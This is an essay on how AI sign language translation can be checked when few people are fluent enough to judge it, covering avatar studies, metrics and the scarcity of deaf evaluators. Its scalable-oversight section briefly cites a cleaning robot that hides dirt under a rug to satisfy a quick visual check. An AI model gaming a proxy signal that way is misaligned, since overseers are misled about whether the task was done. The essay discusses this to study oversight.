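# Overseeing AI Outputs When Few People Can Judge Them: The Case of Sign Language Translation

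## Sign language translation and the problem of checking it

Sign language translation converts meaning between a signed language, such as American Sign Language, and a written or spoken one, such as English. Human interpreters and translators have long done this work, and AI systems now do some of it. Some systems turn video of a person signing into text, and others turn text into video of a signing figure. Checking the result properly takes someone who knows both languages well, and for many sign languages such people are hard to find.

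### Hands, face and space

Sign languages are natural languages that arose in deaf communities, with vocabularies and grammars distinct from those of spoken languages. Educators have also invented codes that sign English words in English order, but these differ from deaf communities' own languages. There is no universal sign language. American Sign Language and British Sign Language are separate languages, even though most hearing people in the United States and Britain speak English. Nobody has an exact count of sign languages. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) gives more than 200, used by an estimated 70 million deaf and hard of hearing people, while Tanzer and Zhang's *YouTube-SL-25* (2024) puts the number above 300. Sign languages have no written form in common use, so a record of signing is a video, and anyone who wants to check it has to watch it.

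Speech mostly delivers words one after another, while signing conveys several things at once. For example, Sandler (2018), in *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language*, analyzes a sentence in Israeli Sign Language that means "The little dog that I found last week ran away." The hands produce, in order, DOG, SMALL, a pointing sign, WEEK-AGO, I, FIND, the pointing sign again, and ESCAPE. Linguists call these written labels glosses. None of the glosses corresponds to the English word "that", and someone who had only the glosses could not be sure how the finding and the escaping are related.

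The signer expresses the missing grammar with the rest of the body. The signer squints throughout the part about the dog to mark it as something the viewer already knows about, and also raises their brows at the end of that part to signal that more is coming. The head moves forward and down, then changes position for "ran away", and a tilt of the torso marks the contrast between the two parts. After the two-handed sign SMALL, one hand stays in the air while the other continues signing. The signer holds it there until just before ESCAPE to keep the little dog as the topic.

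Non-manual features are what the face, mouth, head and torso contribute to a signed sentence, and leaving them out can reverse its meaning. A headshake during an otherwise positive statement negates it, and an eyebrow movement can turn a statement into a question. Signers also use space grammatically. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes how a signer can assign an absent person to a region of the space in front of the body and point there later to refer to that person. In an example from *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages* (2022), "mom gives something to dad", the signer moves the sign for "give" from the mother's place to the father's, and the direction shows who gave and who received.

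Some signing is not in any dictionary. For example, a signer can use a flat hand to represent a vehicle and move it to show the vehicle driving or parking. The review *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that established vocabulary may make up less than 60 percent of what signers produce. A system that recognizes every sign in the dictionary could therefore still miss a good deal of what signers say.

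### The two directions

Sign-to-text systems start from video. In a common design, tracking software records only the positions of a set of points on the signer's body, hands and face in every frame. This record of movement is called the pose. A neural network trained on many examples of signing paired with sentences then converts the pose into text. In older systems, one component labeled the signs with glosses, and another turned the glosses into a sentence. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) points out that glosses were attractive because they are text and so fit straight into existing translation software. But the second component cannot easily recover a squint or a tilt that the glosses left out. Many newer systems go directly from pose to text, including the SL2T model that Google put into phones in August 2026.

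Glosses remain a practical choice for text-to-sign systems because developers can look up each gloss in a dictionary of recorded signs. *An Open-Source Gloss-Based Baseline for Spoken to Signed Language Translation* (2023) divides the work into converting text to gloss, gloss to pose and, optionally, pose to video. The output is a signing avatar, which may look like a cartoon or a filmed person.

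*Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers* (Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that translates English into American Sign Language. A language model turns each English sentence into glosses and notes which non-manual features it needs. Another component assembles a matching sequence of poses, and an image generator renders them as a photorealistic signer. "Do you commute to work by bike?" became a pointing sign for "you" followed by TEND, COMMUTE, WORK and BICYCLE, plus a note that this was a yes/no question. The note makes the signer raise its eyebrows. Without the raised eyebrows, a deaf viewer would take the same hand signs as a statement.

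Sign-to-text systems typically lose track of fingers in bad light, misread fast fingerspelling (words spelled letter by letter with the hands) and miss meaning that the signer conveyed through space or facial expressions. Text-to-sign systems that stitch recorded signs together tend to produce jerky movement, and those that generate movement directly from text have often produced vague, half-formed signs. Both kinds of system can also produce fluent output with the wrong meaning.

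### Who is in a position to notice

Google DeepMind published some of SL2T's output beside the original English sentences, which had been signed in American Sign Language for the model to translate back into English. One original describes a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey that walked upright and had claws like a Velociraptor's. In the output, the creature "eats grey" because the model misread the fingerspelled word "prey". The output also omits the claws. In another example, the output uses the present tense "start" for rugby games that had already kicked off.

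A reader who knows English but no sign language will stumble over "eats grey" and have no reason to question the claws or the tense, because the English there is fine. A non-signer can therefore catch mistakes that spoil the sentence, but only someone who also understands the signing can catch mistakes that change its meaning and still leave good English.

The deaf person who signed may be able to check the translation, since they know what they meant and can read the output. How well this works depends on how well they read the written language, and Google DeepMind notes that deaf people differ greatly in their proficiency in signing, speaking, reading and writing.

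A user test of *ReSCUE* (2026), a system that translates continuous signing as it happens, shows how easily a study can omit a direct check of translation accuracy. Four signers recorded 60 sentences on everyday topics, three systems translated them, and eight hearing participants read and answered the translations. The hearing participants rated whether they could clearly understand the text. The signers rated whether their meaning had come across, judging by the relevance and correctness of their partners' replies. These ratings are a reasonable measure of whether a conversation works, but neither involved comparing the signing with the text, so a mistranslation that drew a sensible reply could score well with both people.

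Hearing users are worse off with text-to-sign translation. A railway company that types in an announcement and gets back a signing avatar cannot check the output if nobody there signs. Staff cannot tell whether the avatar is signing a question or a statement, or even whether it is using the right sign language. They can see that it looks lifelike and moves smoothly, which may well reassure them even though it is no evidence that the meaning is right. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that avatars risk reflecting what non-signers imagine signing looks like.

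Deaf viewers will usually see at once when signing is clumsy or makes no sense. But if a wrong platform number is signed clearly, a viewer who has not seen the English announcement cannot tell that it is wrong. Fluency in the output language is therefore not enough to judge a translation, whether into or out of sign language. A qualified judge needs the source and enough fluency in both languages to say whether the translation keeps the meaning and whether it is good signing or good text.

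### How researchers normally score a translation

Researchers have two main ways to evaluate a translation system for written languages. They can ask bilingual people to compare each output with its source and rate it, or they can use an automatic metric. For an automatic metric, they collect a human translation of the test sentences, called a reference, and a program computes how closely the system's output resembles it. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that the output and reference share. It takes very little computation, but it is crude. It penalizes correct paraphrases and doesn't distinguish harmless slips from errors that change the meaning.

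Sign-to-text research has borrowed these metrics because its output is text, but they don't measure how much of the content a reader gets. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tests this with questions about the content. A human judge could answer all 50 questions in a sample using the human-written reference text. Using a baseline system's translations, the judge could answer 13 of 25 questions about German weather forecasts and only 3 of 25 about everyday Chinese sentences. One translation changed a forecast of snow down to middle elevations to snow above about four hundred metres, which still reads like an ordinary forecast.

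Counting matching words doesn't work for text-to-sign output, which contains no written words. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (Jiang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) groups the alternatives by how they compare the output with the intended result. A program can measure the distance between the system's pose and a human signer's pose for the same sentence, either point by point or after a trained model has condensed each pose into a list of numbers. In back-translation, another AI system translates the signing back into text for comparison with the original sentence.

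These methods save qualified judges time but don't replace them. Someone fluent has to produce the reference, and back-translation relies on a model that learned from human signing and human translations. Only human ratings can show whether a metric rises when translations get better. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the research in 2025 and found that nobody had formally validated the usual metrics against human ratings, for either direction of translation. For a language pair like English and German, researchers can fix this by hiring more bilinguals, but that is harder for most sign languages.

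### Too hard, or too few

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot fully check without help. Writers on the subject have had two different problems in mind.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential account of overseeing AI, treats the problem as a shortage of human attention. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. A person could judge the cleaning by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spare for every training example. People understand the task well enough to judge it and lack only the time. The designers therefore use a signal that is quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from this signal may score well by hiding the mess under the rug. A metric that scores a translation by counting matching words is the same kind of quick check.

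By contrast, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Giving those supervisors more time to check the AI's work may not help. The hope is to find methods for getting trustworthy answers from untrustworthy systems, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

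*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, identifies both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as problems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI will produce more output than people can review long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. They study software, and their analysis of leading open-source AI projects found more code and fewer human review comments per line. This supports their claim about volume, but their claim about which problem will come first is a forecast.

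When competent people exist but are too few, an overseer can still get a true verdict on some outputs, which is impossible when the task is too hard for any human. The overseer has to decide which outputs those people should check and how far to generalize from their verdicts.

Sign language translation is hard to check mostly because too few people can judge it. Any fluent signer can see whether an avatar asked a question, but fluent signers are hard to find, and the shortage already affects how researchers work. For an earlier collection of American Sign Language videos, three native signers spent several months checking that the captions matched the signing. Tanzer and Zhang wanted the same for more than 25 sign languages, but concluded that recruiting even proficient signers across tens of languages was too difficult and expensive. Instead, Tanzer, a hearing, non-native signer with experience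 in several sign languages, sorted the videos over a four-day weekend, partly from outward cues such as whether the captions changed when the signer paused. That was a sensible way to build training data from human signing with human captions, but it would be a poor way to find a missing headshake in a machine's output.

Some languages have almost no one available to judge a translation. Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language arose in a village of about 4,000 people, some 150 of them deaf, and Sandler treats the findings on it as preliminary because adult native signers are so scarce. A system that translated between that language and English might have no available judge at all. Whoever had to approve it would then be no better placed than someone overseeing a machine with superhuman skills. The same problem can arise for a single topic, when the few fluent signers do not know enough medicine or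 law to say whether a technical passage is right.

The number of people who can judge a translation falls to zero most often at the moment of use. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that the literature consistently holds that these systems should support access where human interpreters are unavailable. But an interpreter is also the person best able to spot a mistranslation. If a deaf traveler who does not read English well and a ticket clerk use a phone to translate because no interpreter is there, neither can tell whether the translation is right. A qualified judge can only check the system beforehand, on other sentences.

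## Who is qualified to judge, and how few they are

Testing a sign language translation system before anyone relies on it requires people who can tell a good translation from a bad one. They must be fluent in both the sign language and the written language. How far their judgment should be trusted also depends on their skill in comparing translations, their knowledge of the regional variety, and their independence from the developer. Being deaf, holding an interpreting certificate, or having taken a few years of classes does not by itself qualify someone.

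### What a judge needs

Small physical details can ruin a sign. *The Iterative Development and Evaluation Framework for Kazakh-Russian Signing Avatars* (Imashev and Alizadeh, 2026) mentions a Russian avatar whose oversized head spoils the sign DAD. The sign should start at the forehead, but the avatar starts it at the nose, an error that takes a fluent signer to spot.

Someone can understand both versions of a sentence and still struggle to decide whether one is a fair translation of the other. Suppose an English sentence mentions two people talking, and the signer places one on the left and the other on the right. A judge has to know whether that adds information or is just how the language keeps track of people. Most bilinguals rarely have to make such decisions, unlike translators, who make them all day.

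Knowing the local variety of a sign language includes knowing its manners as well as its vocabulary. When deaf people in Kazakhstan watched a well-known avatar called Anna, they said its eyes seemed to look slightly downward. Imashev and Alizadeh explain that this, together with its side-to-side head movements, could come across in the local deaf community as avoiding the conversation or even as disrespect. A fluent signer from elsewhere might well not have objected.

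Independence is separate from competence, so a deaf translator paid by the developer may be an excellent judge and still be the wrong person to make the final decision.

The World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters already require interpreters to meet several separate conditions for accreditation in International Sign, which deaf people from different countries use with one another. Under the rules that WFD-WASLI (2026) published in March, applicants need advanced proficiency in International Sign and in English, Spanish or French. They also need professional proficiency in a national sign language, years of experience, and recommendations from two deaf people who have seen them work. Examiners then score their interpreting in four areas, such as whether they preserve the message and use correct grammar. Applicants must average at least 3 out of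 5 in every area, so someone who signs beautifully but doesn't convey the message fails. Judging other people's translations is a somewhat different job from interpreting, but the same reasoning applies, because a judge's perfect English does not make up for missing a headshake in the signing.

### People who meet some of the conditions

A deaf person may have signed since infancy but still read with difficulty. Imashev and Alizadeh worked with signers in Kazakhstan, where some deaf people, because of poor schooling, can read words without understanding the whole text. The researchers therefore recorded their questions as signed videos, but these also caused problems. "Competent" and "intelligent" were signed the same way, and the team realized that participants might take "machinelike" to mean that an avatar looked like a car. In the online study, every participant made several video calls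 to an interpreter to have the questions explained.

Such a person is an excellent judge of whether signing is clear and natural, and is often the person the system is supposed to serve, but they cannot compare the signing with a written announcement. They could retell what they understood from the avatar, and a bilingual person could compare the retelling with the announcement. That would be a good test of understanding, but it would again take a bilingual person's time.

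Certified deaf interpreters come closest to meeting every condition. The *Deaf Interpreter Professional Practice Paper* (2025), from the US Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (RID), defines a deaf interpreter as a deaf person who knows two or more languages, has lifelong fluency in signing, and provides interpreting or translation. Some work between two varieties of the same sign language. But the certificate is general and entry-level, and interpreters are expected to check before each job whether they know the subject well enough. Many deaf interpreters have no certificate, and some of these may be just as good.

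Not even all certified deaf interpreters work regularly with written text. Much of their usual work is turning a hearing interpreter's signing into more natural signing for a deaf audience. For *FLEURS-ASL*, a benchmark for comparing systems, Tanzer (2025) hired five of them to translate sentences from English Wikipedia into American Sign Language. Tanzer therefore had to look for interpreters who also had expertise in translating English text.

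Hearing interpreters know both languages and translate for a living, so they should be good judges of English output. They seem to be weaker judges of signed output. According to Tanzer, deaf interpreters mainly improve the facial expressions and body language in their hearing colleagues' signing, which avatars also tend to get wrong. Hearing interpreters may judge signing better than they produce it, since it is easier to notice a missing eyebrow movement than to make one at speed. Still, Jiang and colleagues asked a hearing interpreter only to try out their rating software, and hired native deaf signers for the actual ratings.

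Unlike most interpreters, a hearing child of deaf adults may have grown up with both languages. *Certified Interpreters vs. Certified Deaf Interpreters (CDIs)*, an American handout, makes an exception for such people when it describes signing as a hearing interpreter's second language. But growing up in one signing household does not teach a person to translate, and it may not expose them to much signing from other regions.

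Whether learners are qualified to judge depends on what they are asked to do. Tanzer, who is not a native signer, checked the benchmark recordings and asked for new takes where an interpreter had accidentally left out a detail, but the interpreters decided how to translate. This division seems about right. A learner's report of a missing detail is worth looking into, but a learner who finds nothing wrong has not shown that the translation is good.

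### How many there are

International Sign has a few dozen accredited interpreters. There were 20 at the end of 2015, according to WFD-WASLI's *Pre Accredited Handbook* (2022), and 30 by June 2021, according to *Quality Assurance in International Sign Conference Interpreting at International Organisations*. The number may have grown since, but WFD's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people to choose and access* (2025) still calls the worldwide pool of skilled professionals very small, especially in the Global South. Both counts exclude interpreters who work without accreditation. International Sign is also an unusual case. WASLI's *International Sign* describes it as a contact variety with a limited vocabulary, less conventionalized than a natural sign language.

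American Sign Language has a much larger pool. RID has more than 14,000 members in the United States and abroad, most of whom are not certified deaf interpreters. Ad Astra's *Why ASL Interpreters Are Hard to Find*, an undated page from an interpreting agency, puts the number of nationally certified deaf interpreters at 199. The page is weak evidence for an exact number, but the figure is consistent with the "severe shortage" RID describes more than fifty years after it began certifying deaf people. Including hearing interpreters and uncertified deaf bilinguals, probably thousands of people could say something useful about a translation into American Sign Language.

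More than a few dozen people in the United States can judge a sign language translation, but a particular project may still struggle to find that many, because it needs people who are comfortable with written text, know the subject, have time to spare and do not already work for the developer.

Comparable figures for deaf translators in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom are harder to find. A census of signers would overcount qualified judges, because it would include many people who do not read the written language well or have never compared translations. The size of the panels researchers assemble is a better indication of how many judges they can reach, although a panel may also be small because the budget or the study was small.

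### What a panel costs

Jiang and colleagues tested translation into the three sign languages used in Switzerland. They hired seven deaf judges for Swiss German Sign Language, two for French Sign Language and four for Italian Sign Language, all native signers. Of the seven Swiss German Sign Language judges, four were translators and four were teachers, so at least one was both, and four had never taken part in such an evaluation. The published profile of the panel covers professions, evaluation experience and years of signing, but not how well the judges read German, French or Italian.

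The judges produced 11,471 ratings of 2,650 items, an average of more than four per item. In an early round, a judge could rate about 100 items an hour, for which the researchers paid about 40 dollars. At that rate, all the ratings would have cost about 4,600 dollars.

| Sign language | Judges | Ratings | Hours of work | Cost | Hours per judge, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss German | 7 | 7,861 | 79 | $3,144 | 11 |
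| French | 2 | 1,210 | 12 | $484 | 6 |
| Italian | 4 | 2,400 | 24 | $960 | 6 |
| All three | 13 | 11,471 | 115 | $4,588 | 9 |

About 4,600 dollars is very little for a research project, let alone for a technology company. The estimate leaves out recruitment, instructions in sign language and the researchers' time. Pay of 40 dollars an hour is also arguably too low for such rare skills, but at three times that rate the ratings would still have cost less than 14,000 dollars.

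Making a benchmark takes longer than rating one, though again the hours are not enormous. For Tanzer, the hard part was finding five interpreters. Together they recorded about seven and a half hours of signing, with five to six hours of preparation for each recorded hour, or roughly 37 to 45 hours of preparation in total.

### What money does not buy

Tanzer first found one interpreter through a commercial vendor, then turned to the Deaf Professional Arts Network, a deaf-led media organization, which recruited four more. Candidates needed their own professional recording setup and were paid to translate a sample article. For every interpreter chosen, several others withdrew for logistical reasons or did not suit the material. The articles were short and covered many subjects, while sign language interpreters often specialize or spend time preparing for a single long event.

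A judge needs no studio, so recruiting judges should be somewhat easier. But courts, hospitals and universities also want to hire the people who meet the most conditions. Better pay may persuade these people to spend a day rating avatars, but they would not be interpreting for anyone that day. Better pay also cannot quickly increase the number of qualified people. For example, an applicant for full International Sign accreditation needs at least five years of high-level interpreting in their home country and three years of interpreting International Sign.

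Judges also get tired. At 100 items an hour, a judge has 36 seconds to watch and rate each one. One system that Jiang and colleagues tested fingerspelled every word missing from its dictionary. The judges found this so frustrating that the researchers switched to a version that skipped those words. The researchers knew that skipping words could lose information, but it made the output easier to watch and faster to rate. The average score rose from 22 to 30 out of 100.

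Some of that increase may be a real improvement, since long stretches of fingerspelling are a poor way to communicate. But some may come from the judges' relief at no longer having to sit through them. (The two versions were also not rated on exactly the same number of items.) Either way, the judges were scoring a system that had been changed in response to their own comments.

In a small community, the same fluent signers may appear in a system's training videos, produce the references, advise the developer and judge the output, and this overlap is hard to avoid. Tanzer preferred interpreters who were not prolific on YouTube, because systems train on YouTube videos and a test is less informative if the training data included the person signing. Tanzer could not insist that interpreters be absent from the public web, because too few qualified ones were willing to have their work published.

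The Deaf Professional Arts Network also recruited the person whose translations back into English set the human baseline, a score developers can compare their systems with. That person was a native deaf signer with a background in sign language education. The network therefore recruited both this person and four of the five people who made the test. Nothing about this is improper, and a deaf-led organization is a sensible place to look for skilled people.

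A mistake or a local habit can go unnoticed when everyone involved shares it. If a system learns from one group of signers and the same group judges it, it will score well by copying their style, even if deaf people in another region find the signing odd or hard to follow. Strict rules on independence would help in a large language community, but with two judges for French Sign Language, excluding one for having advised the developer would leave just one judge.

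The accreditation of International Sign interpreters has the same problem. Every applicant needs letters from two interpreters who are already accredited. When only thirty people in the world were accredited, the referees were likely to be the applicant's colleagues, competitors, or both.

### Judging by looks

A developer who cannot find qualified judges may be tempted to rely on people who do not sign, or on software that scores picture quality. In *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling for Sign Language*, Lakhal and Bowden (2025) compared their avatar generator with two others, AnimateAnyone and PENet, by having each produce the same six sequences of British Sign Language. Five people whom the paper describes as native British Sign Language interpreters gave every video two scores out of 10, one for how accurately it conveyed the intended signs and one for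 how realistic it looked.

AnimateAnyone scored higher than PENet on realism (2.33 to 1.73) but lower on accuracy (2.43 to 3.57). It also did better on all three automatic measures of image quality, which compare the generated picture with real footage. Someone choosing between the two by appearance would have picked the one that signed less accurately.

Lakhal and Bowden reasonably infer that what appeals to non-signers does not match signing accuracy, but they did not show the videos to any non-signers. Their evidence is the image-quality scores and ratings from five fluent people on six short sequences, and those ratings varied a good deal. The study directly shows that realism and accuracy can diverge even when the same fluent viewers judge both.

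The most realistic avatar is sometimes also the most accurate. The avatar from Lakhal and Bowden's own system scored highest on both realism (4.07) and accuracy (5.47). Finding this out required people who knew British Sign Language, and they still gave its accuracy little more than half marks.

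## What studies of signing avatars have measured

Most studies of signing avatars recruit likely users, whether or not they can compare a translation with its written source. This is reasonable, since avatars need to be understandable to people who are not professional translators. But researchers use similar names for quite different measures. Depending on the study, "comprehension" can mean a score on a test with right and wrong answers or a rating of how easy the signing was to understand.

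Suppose an avatar at a railway station announces that a train will leave from a different platform. A deaf passenger may recognize the individual signs, understand the announcement as a whole, find the signing natural or pleasant, and accept the idea of avatars at stations. An avatar can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a passenger may recognize nearly every sign, like the avatar and approve of the idea, but still misunderstand the announcement and go to the wrong platform.

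### Recognizing single signs

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital rules in the Netherlands often kept sign language interpreters out. *Exploring automatic text-to-sign translation in a healthcare setting* (Esselink, Roelofsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that translates common medical phrases into Dutch Sign Language. The researchers showed 22 deaf signers an avatar signing 12 sentences, then a human signing the same 12. For each sentence, the viewers gave the meaning of every sign, then the meaning of the whole sentence, and scored its clarity from 0 to 10.

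The viewers identified the avatar's signs correctly nearly as often as the human's (86.9 percent compared with 92.3 percent), but they made different kinds of mistakes. When they failed to identify one of the human's signs, they nearly always gave no answer, and fewer than 1 percent of their answers were wrong. The signs they skipped were often small, quick ones such as YOU and I, which people tend to blend into the neighboring signs. With the avatar, 6.8 percent of the answers were wrong, about as many as were missing.

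Several of the wrong answers were caused by the avatar's mouth movements. Some pairs of signs in Dutch Sign Language, such as RESULT and PASSED or SOMETIMES and MAYBE, use the same hand movement and differ only in the word that the signer silently mouths. The animation software works out mouth shapes from symbols for speech sounds, but the same sound can go with different mouth shapes depending on what follows it. Five of the 22 viewers mistook the avatar's RESULT for PASSED, while nobody made that mistake with the human signer.

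A recognition score does not show this because it counts every sign equally. Missing an optional pointing sign lowers the score as much as missing NEGATIVE in a sentence about a test result, and a blank lowers it as much as a wrong answer.

Researchers can also show signs one at a time, which removes any help from context but also the transitions between signs, which avatars often render poorly. *Attitudes Toward Signing Avatars Vary Depending on Hearing Status* (Quandt, Willis and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 191 users of American Sign Language, 184 of whom were included in the analysis. Participants watched eight individual signs, including MILK, SPAGHETTI and WEDDING, in three versions: a film of a native signer, an avatar that reproduced the same woman's movements from motion capture (a recording of markers on her body), and an avatar that software animated from a coded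 description of each sign.

The comprehension score was viewers' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement "This signing was easy for me to understand." It was 4.62 for the human, 3.79 for the motion-capture avatar and 2.62 for the synthesized one. This is good evidence that motion capture produces clearer-looking signs than that particular animation software. Because viewers didn't have to say what any sign meant, the score can't show how many would have mistaken BACON for something else, let alone whether they could follow a sentence.

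### Understanding whole sentences

In the Dutch study, the gap in comprehension between the avatar and the human was much wider for sentences than for signs. Viewers understood 97.4 percent of the human's sentences and 74.6 percent of the avatar's.

If a viewer recognizes each of the avatar's signs with a probability of 0.87, needs all five signs to understand a five-sign sentence, and makes independent errors, the viewer will understand about 50 percent of such sentences. The same calculation for the human signer gives about 67 percent. Viewers did better than both figures because they could often work out a sentence without every sign, and because many of the avatar's errors fell in the same few sentences. But they exceeded the human's figure by 30 points and the avatar's by only 25, even though the human's left less room for improvement. Viewers can easily supply a missing YOU, but if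 they have seen MAYBE, they have no reason to replace it with SOMETIMES.

Everyone saw the avatar first, so they had already seen each sentence once when they watched the human, and the real gap between the two may be smaller. But viewers could also replay each clip as often as they liked, which a patient talking to a nurse might not want to do. The nine participants who took the test on a video call with the researchers and an interpreter understood 68 percent of the avatar's sentences, while the 13 who took it alone understood 80 percent. Esselink and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that people on the call may have felt awkward about asking for replays. This is only a plausible explanation, because participants chose their own group and the difference was not statistically significant.

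Asking people to write down what they understood also tests their writing. Wasserroth, Avramidis and colleagues avoided this in *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (2025) by asking participants to repeat each sentence in German Sign Language. Nine expert signers, one of them a hearing interpreter, wore augmented-reality headsets that showed an avatar signing railway announcements. Interpreters translated the participants' signing, and the researchers counted how many parts of the original, such as a time or a place, appeared in the translations.

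On average, fewer than half had. Participants mostly reproduced fragments, and some understood nothing of certain announcements. The avatar did not mouth words, so its sign for Hanover was identical to the sign for "blue". Some viewers saw "3" where the avatar had signed "13", which is a serious mistake in a train time such as 13:20.

The avatar's signing was only partly responsible for these results. Participants often missed the beginning of an announcement because they were still looking at the menu they had used to start it. Repeating a long announcement also takes memory, and any mistake by the interpreter would count against the avatar. The researchers did not have enough expertise in German Sign Language to validate their scoring fully, so they treated the figures as a guide and ran no statistical tests on them. They also had no human signer for comparison. Still, participants who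 converse easily in German Sign Language leaned forward and squinted at the avatar, but not at the interpreter.

Another method is to ask viewers which of several scenes the signing describes, so they don't have to write or retell anything. *Design and Evaluation of an American Sign Language Generator* used this method for sentences that show where things are and how they move. Signers could reliably pick the right scene after watching the generated American Sign Language, but often could not after watching signs in English word order. A weakness of this method is that viewers can guess correctly, and with three scenes to choose from, someone who understood nothing would be right a third of the time.

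Any of these tests can be too easy if the sentences suit the avatar. A researcher writing in Sixth Tone, a Chinese online magazine, reports that the main Chinese avatars performed well when the signed sentence had a similar word order to spoken Chinese, but struggled with simple sentences about space or simultaneous events, such as "fish are swimming in water." A developer could report an excellent score by leaving such sentences out of the test. In the first of three studies by Imashev and Alizadeh, the avatar could only make signs with a flat, open hand, so the test consisted of short phrases such as HELLO and I LIKE FISH. It was sensible to start with these phrases, but a good score on them would be little evidence that the avatar could sign a train announcement well.

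### When "I understood it" is wrong

*Beyond Technical Metrics* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, offers the most direct comparison of claimed and tested understanding. It examined Chinese Natural Sign Language, which has its own grammar, unlike the constructed signing system that follows Mandarin. Twenty-four native signers watched statements, questions and negative sentences, some signed by people and some by an AI-generated signer. They rated how well they had understood the clips and also paraphrased them.

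Only 24.5 percent of participants' paraphrases of the AI signing were correct. Participants consistently rated their understanding of the AI clips higher than their paraphrases justified, which the project's four deaf co-researchers called "pseudo-understanding." The gaps between AI and human signing were largest for questions and negatives, where the face and head express much of the grammar, so a test made up only of plain statements would have overstated the system's performance.

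Human signing also scored low, at 37.6 percent. Native signers should normally understand a person signing a single sentence in their own language, so the scoring may have been strict, or the sentences may have been hard to paraphrase without context. The AI's score of 25 percent therefore doesn't show that AI signing gets only a quarter of messages across. Dividing the AI's score by the human's gives 65 percent, and the same calculation for the Dutch avatar gives 77 percent. These ratios are rough, but they are much closer together than the raw scores of 25 and 75 percent. A comprehension score is very hard to interpret without a human signer in the same test.

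One of the Dutch sentences shows how someone can misunderstand without noticing. In it, a doctor tells a patient, "Sometimes the test is wrong, therefore we have to do more research." Twelve of the 22 viewers read the avatar's SOMETIMES as MAYBE. A patient who made the same mistake would think the doctor was saying, "Maybe the test is wrong, therefore we have to do more research."

Nothing about that sentence is odd, so a patient asked whether they understood it will say yes, and might well give it 7 out of 10 for clarity. But the doctor meant that tests in general are fallible, and the patient now suspects that their own result is wrong. Even a real comprehension question can miss this error. If the researcher asks whether there will be more research, the patient will answer correctly. To catch the error, the researcher has to ask something like "Was the doctor talking about tests in general,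 or about yours?"

The error in the question "Have you had a Corona test in the past seven days?" was less dangerous because viewers could tell that something was off. The avatar ran the signs for "past seven days" together, and nine of the 22 viewers misread DAY, which looks very much like MONTH. The viewers gave the sentence an average of 3.7 for clarity, the lowest of the 12. The sentence about tests being wrong was not among the two that scored unusually low, so a hospital that relied on clarity scores would fix the question about the seven days and leave the other sentence unchanged.

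Viewers often seem to have misunderstood the avatar without flagging it. Each of the 22 viewers watched it sign 12 sentences, for a total of 264 possible answers. Based on the published percentages, 56 were wrong and only 11 were missing. Some of the wrong answers were presumably guesses, but viewers who misunderstood a sentence usually still gave an answer.

In some studies, viewers said they understood avatars well, but those avatars had a good deal of help. The European EASIER project developed a translation app and an avatar for several sign languages. *The EASIER Mobile Application and Avatar End-User Evaluation Methodology* (Picron, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's final evaluation. Eight groups of five to seven people, one deaf and one hearing group for each of four sign languages, rated the avatar and then discussed it. Over 92 percent of the legibility ratings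 were 3 or higher on a five-point scale.

But before each pair of animations, participants had watched a human sign the same content, so they already knew what the avatar was about to say. A rating in the middle of the scale also meant that one or two points had been unclear, and those may be all that matters in a platform announcement. The method is fine for the project's purpose, which was to compare versions of the avatar and decide what to improve, but a railway company should not take the 92 percent as the share of passengers who would understand an announcement.

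Participants in *SignGPT* (2026) also had help. Twelve deaf users of American Sign Language rated two systems' signed answers to 1,000 questions, with three people rating each sample. The researchers hid the systems' names and shuffled the order. However, participants saw each signed question along with its translation, and knowing the question makes the answer easier to understand. The researchers also told them to ignore flaws in the rendering as far as possible. This helps a developer find out whether the system chose good signs, but a user can't ignore a blurred hand when the handshape distinguishes one word from another.

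### Finding the signing natural or pleasant

Researchers usually measure naturalness and appeal with rating scales. In the survey by Quandt and colleagues, the three signers ranked in the same order on these scales as they did for ease of understanding. The human scored 4.62 for naturalness, the motion-capture avatar 3.46 and the synthesized avatar 2.17. The synthesized avatar was also rated the creepiest, at 3.61 out of 5. The matching order does not establish that people understand a more natural avatar better.

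That assumption did not hold in Kazakhstan. In their second study, Imashev and Alizadeh showed ten deaf signers an avatar driven by movements extracted from video, one the team had animated by hand, and a human. The participants preferred the facial expressions of the video-driven avatar but translated the hand-animated one more accurately. In the third study, 12 different deaf signers compared the team's updated avatar with two existing ones and a professional human signer. They ranked the updated avatar above an older, rule-based one for likeability and human-likeness, but reported understanding the older one better, giving it an average score of 89.7, compared with 84.6 for the updated one.

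The five-point difference could easily be chance, and with 12 participants the study can't show that the two were equally clear either. Still, making the avatar look better brought no obvious gain in understanding, even by the viewers' own account.

Quandt and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In the first, deaf young adults solved math problems presented by a human and by an avatar. They all preferred the human but did equally well with both. Someone may be able to solve a math problem from the numbers alone, so the equal scores are weaker evidence about language comprehension than they seem. In the second, viewers found a stylized avatar more appealing than a realistic one, but the two were equally legible.

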